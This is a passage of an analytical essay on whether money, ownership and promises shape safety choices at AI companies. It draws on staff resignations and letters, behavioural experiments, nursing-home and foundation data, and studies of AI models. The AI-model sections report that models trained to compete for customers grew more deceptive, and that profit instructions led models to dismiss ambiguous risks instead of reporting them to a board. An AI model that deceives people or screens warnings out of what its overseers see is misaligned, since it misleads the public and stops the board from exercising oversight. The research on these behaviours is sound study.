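*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines the ethical concerns of a broader group of software engineers, using 115 survey responses collected in 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. An engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question.

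One engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his company investigated at once. He also objected to a feature that rounded off the locations of houses, because it would wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, never raised his concern. He imagined the founders answering, "Alright, leave, I guess," because he would have been asking them to close the company.

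The bounded claim needs a limit that an observer can state beforehand, and this provides one. At a frontier AI company, a flaw in a safety test resembles the crane error, and staff can probably get it fixed, but a request not to train the next model is closer to the payday lender's case.

Resigning had mixed results in the study by Widder and colleagues. One company hired a replacement, but a contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he left. Engineers found it easier to refuse work if they had savings or no dependants, and harder if their right to stay in the country depended on their job. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their figures can't show how common such concerns are. They also warn that interviewees may have remembered events in ways that flattered themselves.

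More recent survey evidence suggests that most developers would go along with such requests. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The question about freedoms is vague, and some respondents may have had a legitimate security tool in mind. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), which appears to draw on the same survey, reports that developers often face ethical dilemmas and pressure from their superiors.

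### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and try voice first. Managers pay more attention to critics who might leave, as they did when OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and got Sam Altman back. But when leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this on Nigeria's railways, whose most demanding customers switched to trucks instead of pressing for better trains.

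He also pointed out that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose work affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from an AI company remains exposed to whatever it builds.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they created another competitor. In most versions of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, an extra team raises the risk of disaster. Even before Anthropic had released a product, a false rumour about its plans led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. OpenAI also lost several senior people who might have argued for delay.

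Anthropic's founders could try ideas there that they could not have imposed on OpenAI. They published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by May 2024 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar safety frameworks. Pressure from governments may have influenced those frameworks as much as Anthropic's example did. Anthropic also gave safety researchers at other companies another place to work, which made their threats to leave more credible but also made it easier for them to give up on changing their employers.

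Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee within two weeks of his resignation, though its members included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

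That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former staff from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests they didn't feel safe speaking openly. Meeting these demands would burden a company much less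 than delaying a model, and legislators later turned some of them into law.

### Two public warnings in 2026

The next major staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had far more support. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of such research. OpenAI employee Shantanu Jain added that companies and countries had an interest in going as fast as possible even if this was bad for humanity, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

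Some company leaders supported the letter too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. This was easy for their leaders to do, because the signatories wanted preparations for a possible slowdown and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this wording because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how urgent the danger was. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but still preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

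The letter mainly changed what rivals could assume about each other. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later joined its rival Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company's leaders have more reason to propose an agreement if they know that senior people at rival companies also want one. Altman said that week that the industry might have to slow down, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. But the letter was not binding, and the Hugging Face attack had given both men another reason to speak.

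Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the costly first stage in building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

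In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon also explained why people build something they fear. He thought many people at OpenAI had never really taken in the danger. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The well-meaning founder in the race model reasons the same way.

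Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself, but it drew an admission from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed at the company.

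### Money and silence

Staff who give up money to speak are more likely to be sincere than staff who lose nothing. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could gain from damage to a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. His sacrifice is only weak evidence that he was right. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise on safety, so his warning was mainly about where the industry was heading.

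People who say nothing are harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure. Before OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, a former employee's silence could have meant that they were content or that they were afraid of losing their shares.

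Most AI company employees did not sign the 2026 letter. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff by November, more than four times the total number of signatories from all the companies. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their careers, or never seen it. By contrast, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter in support of Altman, which also protected the value of their shares. The two letters differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that money decided who signed.

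Equity can affect what people believe as well as what they admit. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that if you earn seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things". Anthropic's employees hold shares worth many times that on average. An employee who wants the company to succeed may find the arguments for moving quickly more convincing without noticing why, and an interviewer who asks about it will get an honest but unreliable answer. Anonymous surveys of the same employees before and after they could sell their shares would be better evidence, especially if researchers also surveyed colleagues whose shares were still locked up.

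### Whether to join at all

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. People who worry about AI have argued for years about which choice does more good. Supporters of joining AI companies say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, that someone inside can object before a decision is final, and that outsiders would know much less without people inside. In 2024, critics asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but it kept listing safety roles there.

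Opponents reply that a respected researcher lends the company talent and a reputation for care. Safety work can also speed up a release, because customers want models that follow instructions. And the company may listen politely to a critic without changing anything. Hirschman saw this among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Once colleagues expected an official to object, they could let him speak and then discount what he said.

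Supporters often add that if they refused the job, someone else would take it. If an applicant would get 10% more done than the runner-up, her joining speeds up the company only by that extra work. But the same is true of safety research, which the runner-up could also have done, so the argument makes both the harm and the benefit of joining look smaller. It also fails if many people refuse together, because the company would run out of good runners-up. An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues said of his profession, "This work doesn't get done without us."

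An applicant makes the biggest difference in a post where she would decide something differently from whoever would otherwise hold it. This is the best argument that it matters who holds power, as well as what incentives they face. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI reached an agreement, though both needed money and computing power and each had reason to fear the other. Their leaders' values probably explain part of the difference. But few employees ever have the power to make such a decision, as Amodei did. The ethics workers in the interview studies could only try to persuade others.

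That favours people who join early or rise high, as Anthropic's founders did. But an engineer who had considered working his way into a leadership position told Widder and colleagues that he would have to compromise his ideals "quite heavily" to get there, while still holding on to them.

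## Controlled experiments on people and AI models under incentives

Experiments can separate the effects of character from those of circumstances. Researchers randomly divide similar people into groups, change one group's circumstances and compare what the groups do. Interviews can't separate these effects because the people interviewed chose their own employers, and they may also be wrong about the reasons for their choices. Researchers now run similar experiments on AI models, which they can give the same decision thousands of times under different instructions.

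### Good Samaritans in a hurry

John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) tested students at Princeton Theological Seminary, whose good intentions were hardly in doubt. The students prepared a short talk and walked to another building to record it. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned as part of the experiment. Darley and Batson had told some students they had a few minutes to spare, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they were late.

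Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help (63%), as did ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The students' answers to questions about their religious motives did not predict who offered help. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger, but Darley and Batson found that this had no significant effect on whether they helped.

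The groups were so small that if two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 30%. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald also disputed the conclusion that the parable made no difference. Ten of the 19 students who were going to speak about it stopped, compared with six of the other 21, and a larger study might have confirmed that difference.

Darley and Batson doubted that the late students were callous. Someone was waiting for them, so they had to let down either the experimenter or the stranger. The people in Sharma's imagined launch meeting are in a similar position, because customers are waiting for the model they were promised. But unlike the students, a company can choose what it promises and when.

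### Mice, money and repetition

Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. Participants in Bonn chose between money and the life of a real mouse. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters kept alive those that participants saved. Some people decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed.

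Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the €10. In the market, 72% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech also tested a market with many buyers and sellers, where the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. According to the abstract reproduced by Faunalytics (2015), the setting made little difference for goods with no moral significance. In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that traders excuse themselves by thinking "someone else will". Anthropic's founders gave a similar reason for dropping their promise to pause.

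Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people in Falk and Szech's market traded for ten rounds, while people who decided alone did so only once. They therefore ran an experiment in Zurich with all four combinations of deciding alone or in a market, once or repeatedly. Instead of a mouse, they used a donation of 60 Swiss francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India, and cancelled the donation if participants took up to 20 francs for themselves. In a separate group of 62 people, all but one expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

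The table shows the percentage of participants who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

| Setting | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference when people decided once, and the gap after ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference in both settings. Bartling and colleagues conclude that neither their own data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that markets erode moral values, though they don't rule out that markets sometimes do.

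Both studies classified each person by the lowest price he or she accepted in any round, so a single lapse was enough to count. This explains part of the effect of repetition. But even when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price, about 57% accepted 10 francs or less in each setting, compared with 41% of people who decided once. Outside the market, about 40% of participants named the same price in every round, and they were no more willing to cancel the donation than people who decided only once. The others changed their price between rounds, and Bartling and colleagues suggest that a person who has behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another.

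An AI company faces the same choice at every launch. If it has a 5% chance of skipping an important test each time, and the launches are independent, it has about a 40% chance of skipping one at least once in ten launches (1 − 0.95^10), even if its values stay the same. A company that keeps a safety promise nine times out of ten may still fail to prevent a disaster.

### Forty-five versions of one question

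The dispute over the mice shows how much a result can depend on the details of one experiment. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed this by asking many research teams to design their own online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs they received, and 45 teams delivered working software. In total, 18,123 people took part.

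In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per correct answer. In the competitive version they also won 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a rival, which gave them a reason to lie. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize at a dull task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations in the analysis that treated all the designs alike. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen non-competitor behaves better than a randomly chosen competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

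The results also varied more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The teams rated each other's designs before the experiment, and competition had no clear effect in the better-rated half. So a single striking experiment, including the one with the mice, is weak evidence about competition in general.

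### Bankers who remember that they are bankers

AI researchers work within a profession and a company culture, unlike strangers competing online for a few pence. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) studied people more like AI researchers in this respect. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 for each winning toss. Nobody could prove that any one person had lied, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. Before the tosses, a randomly chosen group answered questions about their work at the bank, while the others answered questions about everyday life.

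The bankers who had not thought about work reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and the bankers who had thought about it reported winning 58.2%, according to Discover. If the second group lied only by reporting losses as wins, they misreported about one losing toss in six. Questions about banking had no such effect on students. The South China Morning Post reported that 80 employees of other banks behaved much like the original group, but that reminding people in other industries of their jobs made no significant difference.

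In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal said the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts dishonest people. The experiment favours the first answer, because both groups had chosen banking and differed only in what they had just been thinking about. Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the data allow another interpretation.

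Attempts to repeat the result failed. Maurer used the same design with a small sample of German cooperative banks and found no more dishonesty than in a comparison group. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) found no significant increase in dishonesty when bankers thought about their work. The replication database FORRT, in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, lists that study as a failed replication.

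Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the others worried about what the study might find, so the researchers expected that only banks with a sound culture had participated. The original finding may be true of one kind of bank, or it may have been a fluke, and the banks that could help settle the question can refuse to be studied. AI companies can also refuse researchers who want to study their staff.

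### What an hour in a laboratory can show

None of these experiments supports the strong claim that values make no difference. *Markets Tempt* quotes a passage reporting that even in Falk and Szech's two-person market, 22.2% of traders never agreed to let a mouse die. In Zurich, about a quarter of the people in the ten-round market never accepted 10 francs or less. They faced the same incentives as everyone else and decided differently. The seminarian study comes closest to supporting that claim, but its result rests on ten late students.

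In the experiment, either partner in a pair could save the mouse by refusing to trade, whereas an engineer who refuses to work on a launch usually can't stop it, because a manager can reassign the work. The same proportion of people with firm values would therefore protect the public much better if each of them had a veto, as participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop recommended.

The effects might be larger or smaller in a real company. An employee with shares worth millions has much more to gain from a bad decision than a participant who can keep 50 pence. Employees also have years to get used to small compromises. But they can consult colleagues, and they have reputations and legal duties that an anonymous participant lacks. The experiments show at most that a pressure can change behaviour, and they give little idea of how much it does so over ten years.

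Experiments of this kind also cannot test the selection claim, because they exclude selection by design. Experimenters assign people to groups at random and try to keep them there until the end, whereas companies promote people who go along and lose some of those who object.

A small average effect could matter more in a race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the developer that takes the fewest precautions can win, so a pressure that hardly affects most developers could still be dangerous if it strongly affects one.

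### Training AI models to win customers

Competition can also shape the software a company uses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available AI models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, voters and attention on social media. In the sales contest, each model wrote two pitches for a real product. Twenty simulated customers, played by another AI model, commented on the pitches and chose one. The training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

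El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou used a separate AI model to check for such behaviour and had people verify its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the second version of the training.

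| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False information in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False information on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

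Nine of the ten rates rose, but mostly from low levels. The largest increase in the paper's summary, 188.6% for disinformation, reflects Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's rate on the same task fell even though its posts became more popular.

The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. Deception rose by 14% under the other method, which increased sales slightly less.

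Deception did not always help the models win. After the first version of the training, Qwen's sales were almost unchanged, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the increase may therefore come from further training of any kind. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate that effect from the customers' influence.

The study still shows how dishonesty can spread without anyone wanting it. Nobody told the models to deceive, and the training kept whatever the audience preferred. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company with honest managers could train its marketing software this way, see its sales rise and not notice that a few more of its claims were false. This resembles the selection claim, except that the process selects among sentences instead of companies.

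### A profit target in the instructions

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) varied only the goal given to eight AI models. The models reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products and decided whether its board needed to know about a possible danger. One document reported that workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, another that near-accidents clustered on one shift, and the third that a chemical's test result lay on the boundary between two hazard classes. Each also included a plausible reassurance from one of the company's experts.

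Some runs included an extra paragraph that made maximising profit the model's main objective. The paragraph did not tell the model to ignore risks, and it warned against both unnecessary alarms and missed dangers. Across 3,600 runs, So compared the models' reports with this paragraph, without it, and with a version that spelled out the costs of both mistakes.

The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of runs without a profit objective, 60.5% with the main profit instruction, and 66.0% with the version that spelled out the costs of both mistakes. Under the main profit instruction, the share of runs in which a model accepted the reassurance and took no action rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the models rated the same dangers as less severe. The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time in every condition, but the share of runs in which a model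 recognised a risk and then used profit to dismiss it rose from 6.8% to 17.1%.

The effect depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk 20.7 percentage points more often under the main profit instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. If the strong claim held for software, different models in the same job would have behaved alike. The differences presumably come from how their developers trained them, though So did not test this. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it had more computing time to reason.

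The average is uncertain because it covers only eight models, and one of So's five statistical checks fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

So's follow-up on wording casts doubt on whether profit itself was the cause. An instruction to maximise growth raised the dismissal rate by 9.7 points, and one to maximise profit raised it by 8.3. An instruction to pursue safety alone had almost no effect, but one to exercise reasonable diligence raised the rate by 6.1 points, nearly as much as profit, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Business language may lead models to dismiss uncertain warnings whether or not it mentions money. An objective that combined profit with safety, somewhat like the duties of a PBC's directors, raised the rate by 6.4 points. That is too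 close to the effect of profit alone to suggest that adding safety helped.

According to So, the effect disappeared when the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire-safety violation. Every model then alerted the board whatever its objective, though So gives no figures for these cases. This fits the bounded claim and suggests that an objective can influence a judgement only when the evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion.

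### When software filters what the board sees

Much of the evidence about frontier models' safety is ambiguous in this way, as Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped its promise to pause. If a company's staff use AI models to summarise test results and choose which ones to report to the board, the objective in those models' instructions could affect what the board learns.

Human managers have always filtered bad news, and it is unclear whether software would do worse, because So did not test managers on the same documents. AI models could still make the problem harder to notice. An organisation may run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions, and they would tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred employees see a worrying report, one may ignore the official objective and tell a director, but identical copies of a model are less likely to include one that acts differently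 from the rest.

An organisation can also lose more reports at each level of screening. Suppose one model screens reports for a department head, a second screens what remains for the board, and each passes on ambiguous reports at the rates in So's study. If their decisions are independent, about 55% of ambiguous reports reach the board without a profit objective and 37% with one. Two copies of the same model would probably drop many of the same reports, so the real loss could be smaller.

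No one in the company would have to want this result, because the incentive would act on software instead of people. A chief executive who cares about safety might approve an instruction to "maximize profitability" because it looks like ordinary business language. Directors who put safety first would then make decisions from an incomplete set of reports, and Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee could keep its full legal powers without learning when to use them.

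One could object that the models were only doing what they were told, but So answers that companies would not want safety warnings dismissed and that the instructions had warned against missing real risks. Which description is right hardly matters to a board, because the warning does not reach it either way.

AI models are easier to test than human managers. A company can give a model the same report with and without a profit objective and see whether its advice changes, which it can't do with an executive who remembers the first attempt. Repeating So's main experiment costs about $123. But someone has to order the test and show the directors the results, and managers who dislike frequent warnings could instead switch to a model that gives fewer.

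## Statistical evidence on ownership and on kept promises

Researchers can't assign owners to companies at random, so the nearest substitute is to follow organisations that change owners but keep doing the same work. American nursing homes suit this method because thousands of them do similar work, investors have bought many of them, and government records show which patients died.

### Nursing homes under new owners

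A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money and a lot of borrowing, and usually hopes to sell them at a profit within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, matched a list of these purchases to records from Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. They followed 4.2 million patients who came for a short stay, usually after a hospital procedure, and counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

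The homes that private equity firms bought were larger than average and mostly in cities. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each home with itself before and after its sale, and allowed for yearly changes in the local market. They also checked that the homes had not been getting worse before the sale.

The homes also took in healthier patients after a sale, which could hide any harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a home near where they live. Distance from a private equity home strongly predicted who went there but was unrelated to the health risks in patients' records.

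To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that living nearer to such a home raises a patient's chance of entering it by 20 percentage points, and that patients who live nearer have 0.34 more deaths per 100. If distance affects deaths only by changing which home patients choose, the extra deaths must all come from the fifth of patients whose choice it changed. Among them, entering such a home therefore causes 0.34/0.20, or 1.7, extra deaths per 100.

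The table gives the estimated changes after a purchase, with and without this method.

| Outcome | Without distance | With distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2% higher | 11% higher |
| Patients' mobility | 6.2% lower | 3% lower |
| Pressure ulcers | 8.5% higher | No change |
| Pain | 10.5% higher | 8.3% higher |

An 11% increase means between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients. Gupta and colleagues kept this estimate in the peer-reviewed version they published in 2024. The gap between 2% and 11% is wide, so the size of the effect depends on whether the distance method is sound. Effects varied between patients, and a few did slightly better in private equity homes.

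The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3% per patient. They added registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, for the sickest patients. This may explain why the extra deaths occurred mainly among relatively low-risk patients.

The homes' reported profits did not change, but their interest payments more than tripled, and they paid more in rent and in fees to their owners. Quality fell most in homes with large financial liabilities and in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where the patient wasn't paying.

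Other researchers have found less harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of falling quality, though it did not cover deaths. Another study they cite found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Competition for patients may therefore protect quality, much as Amodei hopes competition for customers will protect safety.

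These results support the view that an owner's incentives change outcomes even when the work is the same. They don't show that values are irrelevant, because a new owner can also bring in new managers. Every home in the study was already run for profit, so the study compares stronger and weaker pressure to make money.

In both industries, the people at risk often can't judge quality for themselves. AI may be the harder case, because a model can harm people who never paid for it. But nursing assistants have far less leverage than AI researchers, and few of them own shares. Because of these differences, a change of owner at an AI company is unlikely to have an effect of the same size.

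Comparisons between nonprofit and for-profit homes point the same way but are less convincing about cause. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) says that ample earlier research had found lower quality in for-profit homes. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing the two types of home in the medical journal BMJ. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results. Nonprofit homes may attract different patients and staff, so ownership may not be the cause of the gap.

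### Companies that belong to foundations

In northern Europe, some large companies belong to industrial foundations, nonprofits that usually received their shares from a founder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with about three-quarters of the votes and just over a quarter of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, since it received about 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's directors.

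*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examines whether Danish foundations take a longer view than other owners. The working-paper version reports that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often, borrow less, and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour that includes finance and investment.

Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* puts the difference at a factor of five, which surprised the project's leader, Steen Thomsen. Part of the difference is probably because founders rarely give a foundation a business that is about to fail. If so, the foundation-owned companies had already survived their riskiest years when the comparison began.

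Foundation-owned companies do not seem to sacrifice profit for long life. In their review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), the Copenhagen researchers conclude that foundation ownership is financially sustainable, and cite evidence that such companies pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. They also warn that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund some of this work, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019).

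A foundation with real power over a company can also use it to make the company compete harder. In September 2025 Novo Nordisk, which was losing ground to rivals in weight-loss drugs, announced 9,000 job cuts. The next month its foundation moved to replace most of the company's independent directors because it thought they were changing the business too slowly, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board.

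Drug companies, like AI developers, need years of expensive research before they can sell anything. But a regulator decides when a drug is safe enough to sell, and a patent then keeps rivals from copying it for years. A patient owner therefore gives up less by being careful. AI developers have no patent protection for a new model's capabilities, and in the United States no regulator has to approve a frontier model before release.

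Foundation-owned companies also borrow cautiously, while Anthropic has to pay many of its enormous computing bills whatever it earns. In the nursing homes, quality fell most where financial liabilities were high. Both sets of evidence suggest that a company's financial obligations may matter as much as its ownership.

Anthropic's trust is harder to compare with a Danish foundation because the trust's special class of stock carries votes for directors but no claim on profits. The trust therefore gains nothing if the company prospers, and it has no wealth of its own to rescue the company or fund a long delay.

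### Do volunteers escape the iron law?

Wikis have no shareholders or debts, so they are a useful test of whether control narrows when nobody is making money. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested Michels's iron law of oligarchy on 683 wikis that had grown large and complex, using complete records of how their members ran them. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators undid more of the edits made by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill concluded that their data supported Michels.

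This is much better evidence of a general tendency than Michels's single cases, but it shows who held power, not whether the wikis got worse. An early group of administrators might protect a wiki's purpose from newcomers who would ruin it, as Anthropic's founders say they want to do with their Class F share.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) examines the Croatian Wikipedia, where a few administrators held control for about a decade, filled the site with far-right bias and banned people who objected. The Serbian edition was of similar size and age and faced similar threats, but largely escaped capture. Interviews with editors suggested that the Croatian edition was more vulnerable partly because it had been less open in its early years and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only two main cases, but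 it implies that formal rules can matter even among people who share an ideal.

### The missing study of public benefit corporations

Nobody seems to have published a study of public benefit corporations comparable to the one on nursing homes. The available evidence is mostly about whether companies comply with reporting rules. In 2015 the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he sampled had published the social performance report that state law required. Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, which the company need not publish.

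Comparing PBCs with ordinary companies would show little about the effect of the legal form, because founders who care about a public purpose are more likely to choose it. American states introduced benefit corporation laws at different times, starting with Maryland in 2010, so a better study could compare similar companies in states that already offered the form and states that did not, using a measure such as workplace injuries or pollution. Even then, most of the companies studied would be small, with far less money at stake than Anthropic.

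### Eight promises to the White House

The same difficulty affects studies of promises, because companies choose what to promise. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team then settled the rest.

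The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 requirements and Anthropic met 24, but the scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so the order of these two companies means little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large to be explained by scorer disagreement, although Apple had less time than the others and fewer AI products to report on.

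The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero while the score table gives it full marks. Both figures are low, though a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public.

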